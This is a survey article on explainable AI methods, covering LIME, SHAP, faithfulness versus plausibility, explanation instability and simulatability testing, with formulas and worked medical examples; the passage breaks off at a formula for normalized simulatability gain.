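# Approaches to explainable AI: simulation, traceability and plain-language explanation, and their limits

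## What it means to explain a machine learning system

Explainable AI is the set of methods for showing people why a machine learning system produced a given output. People wanted such explanations from earlier programs too. In the 1970s, researchers built MYCIN, a program that diagnosed bloodstream infections using handwritten rules and could list the rules behind each diagnosis. A system that learns from data can't provide such a list because nobody wrote rules for its decisions.

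A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the process of setting them. For example, to train a model that estimates how likely a pneumonia patient is to die, developers feed it the records of past patients (age, blood pressure, other illnesses), compare each estimate with what happened to the patient, and shift the parameters slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. After many rounds, they stop changing the parameters and run the function on new patients. A small model of this kind may have a dozen parameters, one weight for each input, while a large language model, which writes text by predicting one word or piece of a word at a time, has billions.

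Training sets a parameter to a value that lowers the error, and that value need not correspond to anything a doctor would call a reason. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) points out that even a simple linear model may link vaccination to a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Deep neural networks are harder to explain because they pass the input through many layers of small computing units, or neurons. Each layer works on the numbers that the previous layer computed (its activations), so the effect of one parameter on the output depends on a great many others. Some models are opaque because a company keeps the formula secret. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) counts both kinds of opaque model as black boxes.

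Researchers disagree about how unreadable large networks are. In late 2025, the front page of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the maker of the Claude models publishes its research on network internals, stated that "nobody really knows how they work internally". *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the outlook is much better. It counts the positive and negative halves of each neuron's range separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons a model needs for each piece of text it processes. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. So even if every neuron had a clear label,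 the complete account of one output would be a very long list of labels, and someone would still have to shorten it into a form that a doctor or a loan applicant could use.

### What people want from an explanation

Lipton traces the demand for explanations to the fact that a model's score on test cases doesn't capture all the consequences of using it in the world. One of his examples is a pneumonia model, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. This was correct in the data, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that made these patients low-risk. No accuracy score would have revealed the problem, since the test patients had received the same extra care. Asthma was a shortcut,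 a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data for the wrong reason. Finding such faults is one of the main uses of an explanation.

A person affected by a decision, such as an applicant whom a bank has refused, needs to know what they can dispute. Lipton argues that an explanation for this purpose has to make claims that someone could show to be false, and that it must be possible to change the decision if they are. A doctor looking at a model's prediction needs to decide whether to rely on it for a particular patient. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, add scientific discovery as another purpose, because a model may have picked up a regularity that researchers have not noticed.

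One explanation will seldom serve all of these people. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, therefore ties the quality of an explanation to its audience and purpose. A developer checking whether a model relies on shortcuts can use an approximate explanation of the whole model, but that explanation is no use to the refused applicant if it is wrong about their application.

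### Three routes, and IBM's version of them

Call the model whose behavior needs explaining the target model. There are three main ways to go about it.

One way to explain a machine learning system is to imitate or predict it. A researcher fits a surrogate model, simple enough to read, to the target model's outputs, either everywhere or (as in LIME, the best-known method) near a single case. Researchers apply the same idea when they test whether a person who has seen an explanation can predict what the target model will do. Another way is to trace the output back to the inputs and internal steps that led to it. DeepLIFT, for example, compares a network's activations on the real input with its activations on a neutral one and gives each input feature a share of the difference. The third way is to put the reasons into ordinary language. Often the target model itself writes the explanation,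 either as a chain of thought before its answer or as an account afterwards.

Suppose a model estimates one patient's risk of death at 12%, compared with 6% for a typical patient. Imitating the model might yield a rule such as "patients over 65 with low blood pressure are at high risk", which reproduces the model's output for similar patients. Tracing the calculation might yield a short table in which age adds five percentage points, blood pressure adds three, and asthma subtracts two. A plain-language explanation might be that low blood pressure is dangerous for an elderly patient. All three explanations could be true of the model, but any one could be false even if the others were true.

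IBM's *What is explainable AI?* (2023, updated February 2026), a widely read introduction, divides the methods slightly differently. It lists prediction accuracy, with LIME as the example; traceability, with DeepLIFT as the example; and decision understanding. The first two correspond roughly to imitation and tracing. IBM uses the third to mean training the people who work with a system, so that they come to trust it and see how it reaches its decisions. Such training may be worthwhile, but it differs from explanation in words because it doesn't explain any particular output, such as why the model flagged a certain patient.

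### Local, global and post hoc

Two older distinctions apply to all three routes, and recent work such as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) still sorts the field by them. One is between local explanations, which cover one output or a small group of similar ones, and global explanations, which cover the model's behavior as a whole. The table of percentage points above is a local explanation, while a statement that the model generally gives older patients a higher risk is a global one. The two can disagree and both be correct, because a feature that matters little on average may determine the output in a particular case.

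The other distinction is between explaining a model after it is built and building a model that people can read directly. Post hoc explanations do the first, for models that were not built to be readable. Readable models include short lists of rules and small decision trees. Rudin argues for using them in high-stakes decisions, reasoning that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, since nobody would need the original model if the explanation matched it completely. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly criticizes post hoc methods for language models because they rely on approximations to the model's computation.

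The label "readable" can also be misleading. Lipton notes that a deep enough decision tree, or a linear model with enough inputs, may be harder to understand than a compact neural network. Several studies have also cast doubt on whether attention weights, which language models assign to the words of the input, reveal what drives the output. Researchers had previously regarded these weights as a built-in explanation.

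### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, a distinction that most of the later literature relies on. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either one without the other. The paper's worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive explanation that does not reflect what the model did. The judge would have been better off with no explanation, because they would probably have been more likely to question the prediction.

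An explanation can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. When the answer is correct, it highlights random meaningful words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve. Yet every explanation would be false, because the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. (Such a system would need some way of telling when it was wrong, but a weak correlation between nice-looking explanations and correct answers is enough.) Usefulness is therefore a third property, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats it as separate from the other two.

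Plain-language explanations are especially prone to this problem. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that language models produce convincing explanations because developers train them on vast amounts of human writing and then on people's ratings of their answers. Neither step rewards a model for giving explanations that match its computation.

Jacovi and Goldberg also think it a mistake to treat faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes, so it loses information, and a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. They ask for a graded measure that would let researchers call a method faithful enough for a given task or kind of input. No such measure existed in 2020, and researchers still haven't agreed on one.

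### Accuracy and fidelity

Faithfulness is also easy to confuse with accuracy and fidelity, which researchers can measure by counting. Accuracy is the share of a model's outputs that are correct, and fidelity is the share of a surrogate model's outputs that match the target model's. Suppose the target model gives a yes-or-no warning for each of 100 patients and is right about 80 of them, while a surrogate gives the same output as the target model for 95. The target model's accuracy is then 80%, and the surrogate's fidelity is 95%.

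The surrogate's own accuracy could be anywhere from 75% to 85%. If all five disagreements fall on patients whom the target model got wrong, the surrogate is right about 85 patients and predicts better than the target model. That doesn't make it a better explanation, because a surrogate should also reproduce the target model's mistakes. IBM's introduction is unclear on this point. It describes checking "prediction accuracy" by comparing the explanation method's output with the results in the training data, whereas LIME fits its simple model to the target model's outputs, right or wrong.

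Rudin objects that a surrogate that agrees with the original model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, so nobody can trust its explanations. This seems too strong as far as outputs go, because anyone with access to both models can run them on the case at hand and discard the explanation if the outputs differ. Rudin also objects that two models can agree on every case and still use different information, which is harder to answer.

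COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores as a surrogate, found that race mattered in the surrogate, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate could use race to imitate a model that does not, even if it matched every score. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond those correlations. Because the formula is secret, neither Rudin nor ProPublica can prove whether it does.

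### Checking an explanation when nobody knows the true reasons

Explanations of COMPAS are hard to check because the system is secret. For most neural networks, the problem remains even when every parameter is public, because nobody has a list of the model's true reasons to compare an explanation with. Sun starts from this problem, as do Agarwal and colleagues. Asking people to grade explanations does not solve it. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation, so human grades measure plausibility. Researchers can sometimes build artificial tasks in which a correct output reveals which intermediate steps must have taken place, but Sun notes that results from such tasks may not carry over to others.

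What remains is indirect testing, which comes in several kinds:

- In an ablation test, researchers remove the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes, or keep only those inputs and see whether it stays the same.
- In a counterfactual test, they alter the input, for instance by inserting a word, and if the output changes they check whether the explanation mentions the alteration.
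- In a hint test, they slip a cue to some answer into the question and check whether the model's written reasoning admits to the cue when the answer follows it.
- In a reasoning edit, they cut a chain of thought short or plant a mistake in it and see whether the final answer changes.
- In a randomization test, they scramble the model's parameters, and a method that goes on producing the same explanations has failed.
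- In a simulatability test, an observer tries to predict the target model's outputs, usually once with the explanation and once without it.
- In a user study, people make real or realistic decisions with and without explanations, and researchers compare the results.

The last two tests measure something other than faithfulness. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes simulatability as a test of usefulness, and the punctuation example shows how a false explanation can do well in a user study. The other tests measure faithfulness more directly, but each relies on an assumption. For example, removing words from a sentence leaves a text unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. These tests are worth running because the explanation could fail them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this a formal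 requirement, under which a check that could not refute an explanation does not support it.

The tests also give conflicting results. Sun trained language models to score higher on one measure of the faithfulness of their written reasoning, then scored them on other measures, and the gains did not consistently carry over. A claim that a method is "faithful" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test it passed.

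Few papers on explainable AI report studies with people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the literature with a professional librarian and found 18,254 papers with keywords about explainability or interpretability. Only 128 of them, or 0.7%, reported a human study. Some of the others didn't need one, since researchers can test a tool for debugging networks by checking whether it finds bugs. But many papers in the field claim to offer explanations that people can understand, and most of those claims haven't been tested with people.

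## Imitating a model with a simpler one

A global surrogate imitates the target model on every case. A researcher can build one by recording the target model's outputs on a large set of cases and fitting a small decision tree to them. As *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) notes, the method requires only the target model's inputs and outputs, so it works even when a company keeps the model secret.

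A tree short enough to read usually can't follow a complicated model everywhere. Several trees may also imitate the target model about equally well, a drawback that *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) points out. One might split patients by age first and another by blood pressure, and the target model's outputs would give no reason to prefer either. Local surrogates ease the first problem by imitating the target model only near one case, but they don't solve the second.

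### How LIME explains one case

LIME is short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a way to explain any classifier without looking inside it. It works as follows:

1. Describe the case as a list of parts that a person can recognize, each either present or absent. In a text the parts are words, and in a photo they are patches of similar pixels.
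2. Make several thousand altered copies of the case by switching off random parts, which means deleting words or graying out patches. For tables of data, the standard software instead adds random noise to the numbers and draws categories at the rates found in the training data.
3. Run the target model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original case.
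5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from the parts, using only a few parts and counting errors on heavily weighted copies more.
6. Read the coefficients. A large positive one means that the part pushes the output up for cases like this one.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the procedure as a single minimization:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the case, f is the target model, and G is the set of simple models from which LIME may choose. The explanation ξ(x) is the model g that makes the total in brackets smallest. The first term is the loss, which measures how badly g imitates f near x:

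L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the altered copies. Each copy is written as z, the form the target model reads, and as z′, a list of ones and zeros for the parts that are present or absent. The weight πₓ(z) comes from a kernel, a function that falls with distance: πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the distance and σ sets the width of the neighborhood. The last term, Ω(g), penalizes complexity. In the paper it is zero if g uses at most K parts and infinite otherwise, with K set to 10 in most of the experiments. Trying every set of K parts would take too long, so the algorithm picks the K parts with lasso, a kind of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fits the coefficients by least squares.

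Such explanations cannot account for some behavior. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photos as "retro". No list of image patches can explain that label, because the sepia tone covers the whole photo. They also acknowledge that no linear model will be faithful if the target model is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained.

### A patient with two findings

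A small example shows both what LIME gets right and what it misses. Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of death from two yes-or-no findings, a and b, which are 1 if present and 0 if absent:

f(a, b) = 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.2b + 0.4ab

The last term is an interaction, which adds 0.4 only when both findings are present. The patient has both, so the risk is 0.9. There are only four possible copies, so LIME can use all of them instead of sampling. This example assumes that a copy's weight halves with each finding changed, as it does under LIME's kernel if the squared distance is the number of changes and σ has a suitable value.

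| Findings in the copy | Target model's risk | Weight | Surrogate's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Only a | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Only b | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.08 |

The best linear fit is g(a, b) = −0.08 + 0.47a + 0.47b, so a doctor would see two equal bars of 0.47. The weighted R-squared, the share of the weighted variation in the target model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, is about 0.92. That looks like a good fit, and the explanation correctly shows that both findings raise the risk and matter equally.

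But the surrogate hides the interaction between the two findings, which is the most important fact about this model. Removing either finding would lower the patient's risk by 0.6, from 0.9 to 0.3, and then removing the other would lower it by only 0.2. The bars show a drop of 0.47 for each. The surrogate also gives a patient with neither finding a negative risk, which is impossible. The bars also depend on how the copies are weighted. If all four count equally, each coefficient is 0.40 instead of 0.47.

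### Shapley values and SHAP

Another way to arrive at 0.40 comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members, according to how much each one adds. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on earlier uses of the rule in machine learning to create SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which treats the features as the team and the model's output as the winnings. The share of feature i is

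φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where M is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the size of that set. The value v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The second bracket is therefore the change in output when i joins S. The first is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In other words, add the features one at a time, note how much the output changes when i arrives, and average over all the orders.

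Two findings can be added in two orders. Starting from a risk of 0.1 with neither finding, finding a adds 0.2 if it comes first (0.1 to 0.3) and 0.6 if it comes second (0.3 to 0.9), an average of 0.4. The same is true of finding b. The two averages add up to 0.8, exactly the difference between this patient's risk (0.9) and that of a patient with neither finding (0.1). LIME's coefficients add up to 0.93, which has no particular meaning.

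Lundberg and Lee emphasize this difference. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. They also show that a LIME-style regression produces Shapley values if it uses a particular kernel instead of LIME's. That kernel gives infinite weight to the copies with all features and with none, which forces the surrogate to match the target model exactly at those two points. KernelSHAP, the version that works on any model, uses this regression to estimate Shapley values. It is therefore a surrogate too, but hardly a local one, because copies that keep almost none of the patient's features get as much weight as those that keep almost all.

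A model usually can't run with a feature missing, so the software substitutes values from a background dataset. The choice of dataset affects each feature's share of the prediction. If half the background patients have each finding, independently of the other, the average risk is 0.4 and each finding's share falls from 0.40 to 0.25. Both figures are correct, but 0.40 is a share of the difference from a patient with neither finding, while 0.25 is a share of the difference from the average background patient.

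A division of credit that people find natural can also mislead them about what would happen if a feature changed. Lundberg and Lee told people about a sickness score that is 2 for a patient with both fever and cough, 5 for a patient with only one of them and 0 for a patient with neither, then asked them to divide the credit for a score of 2. The answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with LIME. Each symptom's Shapley value here is +1, so a doctor who reads it as a forecast of the effect of treatment could expect curing the fever to lower the score, when it would actually raise it from 2 to 5.

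*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) extends the point to every method whose scores are linear and add up to the output, such as Shapley values. For reasonably flexible kinds of model, a small increase in a feature can raise one model's output and lower another's, even though the feature has the same score in both. Someone who sees only the scores can do no better than guess which model is which.

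Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, object that Shapley values also give credit to features that the model does not use for the case at hand. Suppose a model calculates risk from age and blood pressure in adults, and from weight and temperature in children. Weight has no effect on an adult's output, but its Shapley value will generally differ from zero, even with exact computation and independent features. This is because some of the sets S leave out the fact that the patient is an adult, so the calculation averages over children too. Amoukou and Brunel report that LIME has similar trouble with such models. One reasonable defence of Shapley values is that they describe all the steps from an average patient to this one, and weight matters at some of those steps. But an adult who asks what drove their own result is probably asking a narrower question.

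### What happens when the software runs twice

Four copies cover every combination of two findings, but 30 findings have more than a billion combinations. LIME and KernelSHAP therefore draw a few thousand at random, and a second run on the same patient draws different ones.

How much this matters varies widely. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, reran both methods on the same 120 people from a US census dataset, with the same target model. As a share of total credit, the score for age moved about five times as much between LIME runs as between KernelSHAP runs. Even so, LIME's typical movement was under half a percentage point, and the top three features usually stayed the same. For photos, *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images, and the rankings of patches agreed well, at 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1.

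In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) tested how far down a feature ranking the order is reliable. They ran each method 50 times on each of 50 cases from four datasets, two of them medical. When the target model was a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), SHAP's scores were nearly identical across runs on the diabetes data. On the heart disease data, scores near the bottom of the ranking overlapped more. SHAP's order was reliable at least as far down as LIME's for 74% of patients, and the reverse was true for 36%, with ties counted in both figures.

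The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* describes LIME's instability as an obstacle to high-stakes clinical use and suggests it may partly explain why anesthesia researchers have adopted SHAP more widely. *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, a study of UK primary-care records, reports that both methods are popular for predicting disease, although their reliability in clinical settings has had little rigorous testing.

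SHAP can be unstable too. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the model and the case fixed and drew a new set of 100 background records for each run. For one type of neural network on a large credit dataset, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. With the same type of network on diabetes data, the usual top feature ranked first about 96% of the time. The scores hardly changed on either dataset, but when several features have almost equal scores, a tiny change is enough to reorder them. The runs that Patel compared seem to have shared one set of 40 background records, which would help explain why KernelSHAP looked so much steadier there.

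*Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) reports that, on a neural network, LIME and SHAP had average robustness scores below the study's cut-off of 0.50 and well below those of DeepLIFT, which traces the output back through the network. The study therefore dropped LIME and SHAP from its main analysis.

More samples reduce the noise, but the number needed can be very large. *GLIME* (2023) derives how many samples are enough to bring LIME close to the answer it would give with unlimited sampling. That number grows more than 16-fold with every added feature, and steeply as the neighborhood narrows. This is a worst-case guarantee and most cases will need far fewer samples, but the need still rises with more features and narrower neighborhoods. Computing time is also a constraint. One KernelSHAP run over 9,000 test cases took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on a graphics processor.

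### How wide is the neighborhood?

LIME's width σ has no correct setting. In the two-finding example, the coefficients are 0.40 when every copy counts equally, 0.47 when the weight halves with each change, and 0.56 when it falls to a tenth with each change. As the neighborhood shrinks, they approach 0.60, the true effect of removing one finding from this patient. A very narrow neighborhood would be best here, but in a model with many features it leaves few copies with much weight, which increases the random noise.

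*Explaining the Explainer* (2020) calculates LIME's average coefficients exactly for cases where the model being explained is linear. The coefficients are proportional to the model's true slopes, but changing a single parameter of LIME can make an important feature disappear from the explanation. The guide *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a poorly chosen neighborhood may capture noise, and that explanations are least stable for unusual patients and those near the border between two predictions. Doctors often want explanations most for these patients.

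In a wide neighborhood, distant copies can dominate the fit. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a small neural network on artificial data, picked 50 points where it rated two classes about equally likely, and fitted a simple surrogate around each. The average squared disagreement with the network was 0.054 over the whole neighborhood but 0.109 in the innermost region, which contained only 4.3% of the test points. At the 50 points themselves, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average. Burger didn't weight the copies by closeness, as LIME does, and such points are probably hard cases, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use. Still, a good average score can hide a poor fit at the point the user asked about.

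### Patients who don't exist

LIME and the usual version of SHAP change features independently. In real data, features are correlated, so many of the altered copies describe patients who are very unlikely to exist, and the target model's output for them may be a poor guide to its output for real patients.

Suppose that in practice patients have either both findings or neither. A second model, h(a, b) = 0.1 + 0.8a, ignores b completely. It gives 0.9 to patients with both findings and 0.1 to patients with neither, exactly as f does, so the two models agree on every real patient. LIME gives each finding a weight of 0.47 for f, but for h it gives a 0.80 and b zero. The whole difference comes from copies with only one finding, which match no real patient. LIME has arguably detected a true difference between the models, but it is a difference in how they extrapolate, which a doctor would never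 encounter with real patients.

Such copies are common. *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (2019) found that LIME's copies differ significantly from the training data. Burger applied a test for unusual records to the census data. It flagged 35.9% of the copies made by the standard software and 10.1% of the real records held back for comparison. In a breast cancer dataset, the radius and perimeter of a cell nucleus are almost perfectly correlated. When Burger varied them independently, about two-thirds of the copies looked unusual. That share fell to 12% when the copies preserved the correlation.

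SHAP has the same problem when it fills in missing features from the background without regard to the known ones. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that KernelSHAP's explanations may then be very wrong, even for a simple linear model. They instead fill the gaps with values that fit the known features, but this changes what the scores mean. If half of all patients have both findings and half have neither, the independent method gives a credit of 0.40 to a and zero to b in model h. The conditional method gives them 0.20 each, because knowing that b is present reveals that a is too, even though h never uses b. Researchers sometimes describe this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data. Someone checking whether a model uses race would want the former, since under the latter race could receive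 a score merely because it correlates with a feature the model uses. Rudin suspects this confusion in ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS.

Patel cites work by Slack and colleagues showing that a dishonest developer can exploit the unrealistic copies to make LIME and SHAP explanations of a biased model look harmless. The model discriminates against real people but gives unbiased results on the copies from which the methods build their explanations.

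### Disagreement on the same case

A user who runs several explanation methods on one case will often get different explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared about which features came top, in what order, and whether each pushed the output up or down, but didn't mind that the scores were on different scales.

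Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures, such as the share of top features that two explanations have in common and the share that also have the same rank. They compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods that use gradients (how fast the output changes with each input). For a neural network trained on COMPAS records, which have just seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. But LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on photos (a rank correlation of 0.90) when both used the same large patches.

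The researchers also showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or didn't know what to do.

More recently, *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compared SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which measures how much a model's accuracy drops when one feature is shuffled across all patients. The highest correlation between any two of the methods' feature rankings was 0.11. The study presents this as the first quantitative evidence in its field that the methods measure different things. The result is evidence that reporting only one method gives clinicians a partial picture, but the comparison is uneven because permutation importance concerns the model's accuracy over a whole population, whereas LIME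 and SHAP concern its output for individual patients, whether or not that output is correct.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that much of the reported disagreement is of this kind. It holds that a conflict between two methods is informative only if both use the same baseline, altered copies and way of handling missing features. The two-finding example supports this because 0.47, 0.40 and 0.25 are all correct results of different calculations. So disagreement doesn't prove that any of the methods is broken. But bar charts are rarely labelled with the calculation that produced them, and most readers wouldn't know there was a choice.

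### Checking a surrogate

Local fidelity is the easiest property to check, since anyone can run both the surrogate and the target model on fresh copies and compare their outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users the result. In Patel's experiment, LIME's median R-squared was only 0.545, so the typical explanation missed nearly half of the variation in the model's output around the person. A score that low is a good reason for caution, but a high score is weaker evidence, because it may come mostly from distant or unrealistic copies, and even an R-squared of 0.92 was compatible with a large hidden interaction.

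High fidelity also doesn't show which coefficients are right. Burger fitted LIME's linear model to real records near each case, and then to the same records after shuffling every column, which breaks the links between features. The top feature changed in 20.4% of cases, compared with 8.0% when Burger only redrew the sample. The average squared error on separate records barely changed, from 0.00642 to 0.00656. Burger considers neither set of coefficients automatically incorrect, because linear models can describe different aspects of the same curved function. That seems right, but it means a good fit doesn't justify treating the top feature as a fact about the target model.

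Repeating the explanation detects only random noise. A program that gave every patient the same ranking of features would pass this test perfectly. Hwang and colleagues found a less extreme case when they condensed the background data into a few typical records. The runs then agreed much better, but on the large credit dataset their top three features usually differed substantially from those computed with the full background data.

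LIME's explanations can be checked most directly on models known to use only a few features. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two kinds of readable classifier on product reviews, restricted each to at most 10 words per review, and found that LIME recovered over 90% of those words on average. This measure, recall, doesn't penalize wrongly included words or wrong weights, and the test only works on models simple enough not to need LIME. Theory gives some reason to doubt that the result extends to more complex models. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proves that, with enough samples, LIME ignores features that a linear model doesn't use. It also finds artifacts that may produce misleading explanations for models that divide the inputs into boxes, as decision trees do.

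### What an approximation is good for

The argument for local surrogates is that a user may not need to know how the model works internally. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it had labeled a wolf. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snowy background, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The explanations could reveal the problem without getting the size of the effect right or describing how the network recognizes snow.

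Another of their classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-back posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", from the message headers. The classifier scored only 57% on new web pages about the two subjects. The researchers then asked online workers with no training in machine learning to read LIME's explanations and strike out irrelevant words. After three rounds, or about 11 minutes of editing per classifier, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages. These are favorable examples, because the faults were large and obvious to anyone who saw the right word or patch. People might well miss a subtler fault, such as an interaction between two features that each look reasonable.

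Many of LIME's weaknesses come from particular choices that developers can change. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and Hepburn (2019), in *bLIMEy*, treat LIME as one member of a family of surrogates with interchangeable parts. For example, a hospital could draw its copies from similar real patients, or fit a small tree that can show an interaction. Repairs can have side effects. In *Inpainting Insights*, filling the hidden parts of photos with realistic content made the explanations somewhat less stable than plain LIME's. If a readable model predicts as well as the target model, there is a case for using it directly, without a surrogate.

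A surrogate is most useful for raising suspicions that someone then checks on the target model. A developer who sees the highlighted snow can put the same husky on grass and run the classifier again. A doctor who wants to know how the estimate would change without finding *a* can run the model with *a* switched off and get the exact answer, 0.3, without needing a coefficient.

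## Testing an explanation by predicting the model

The simulatability test measures how much an explanation improves an observer's predictions of a model's outputs. Someone who understands a model should be able to predict some of its outputs without running it. This is useful because a doctor can rerun a model with one patient's details changed, but nobody can rerun it for every patient it will ever assess.

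The test works for every kind of explanation because it scores only the observer's predictions. It can therefore compare a chart of LIME coefficients, a highlighted sentence and a paragraph of reasons. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applied it to tools that read a language model's activations and found that they did not improve the observer's predictions.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

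In forward simulation, the observer sees an input and predicts the model's output. For example, a doctor who has studied explanations of a risk model's past warnings might predict whether it will give a warning for a new patient. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees an input and its output, then predicts the output after a particular change to the input. The doctor might see a patient who triggered a warning and predict whether the model would still give one if the patient's blood pressure were normal.

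Both tests are easy to get wrong. A LIME explanation normally comes with the model's predicted probability, so an observer who sees the explanation for the test case can read the answer from it. An observer can also ignore the model, guess the true answer, and score well if the model is accurate.

Hase and Bansal ran the first experiments with people that avoided all of these problems, reported in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). They recruited 32 undergraduates and used two neural networks. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census records whether a person earned over $50,000. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted its outputs for the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, students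 predicted the model's output for an altered input before and after seeing an explanation of its output for the original input.

Because the first round used the same examples, any improvement should come from the explanations. No explanation gave away the answer, because the forward test explained different cases from the ones students had to predict, while the counterfactual test explained the original cases and asked students to predict the model's output on altered versions. The forward test had equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs, so a student who always chose the true label would score 50%. Students had to predict every case, so a method could not score well just because its explanations applied to a few easy ones.

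The five explanation methods mostly made no clear difference. Only two of 20 comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. LIME improved predictions of the census model by about 11 percentage points, from a baseline of 71%. A method that compares each case with a similar known case improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points, from 63%. The margins of error were about nine points either way, so the study could easily have missed smaller benefits.

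Students struggled to predict the model's output in one example, where a positive review called a film "bittersweet". The altered version replaced that word with "teary" and changed two others, which flipped the model's output to negative. LIME had given all three original words tiny weights, so its explanation didn't suggest that changing them would flip the output. Across all the explanation methods, only 7 of 13 responses were correct.

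The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. Asking users whether they like an explanation may therefore not show whether it helps them predict the model.

### A score for the improvement

A six-point improvement means more when there is less room to improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the improvement by the largest one possible:

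normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

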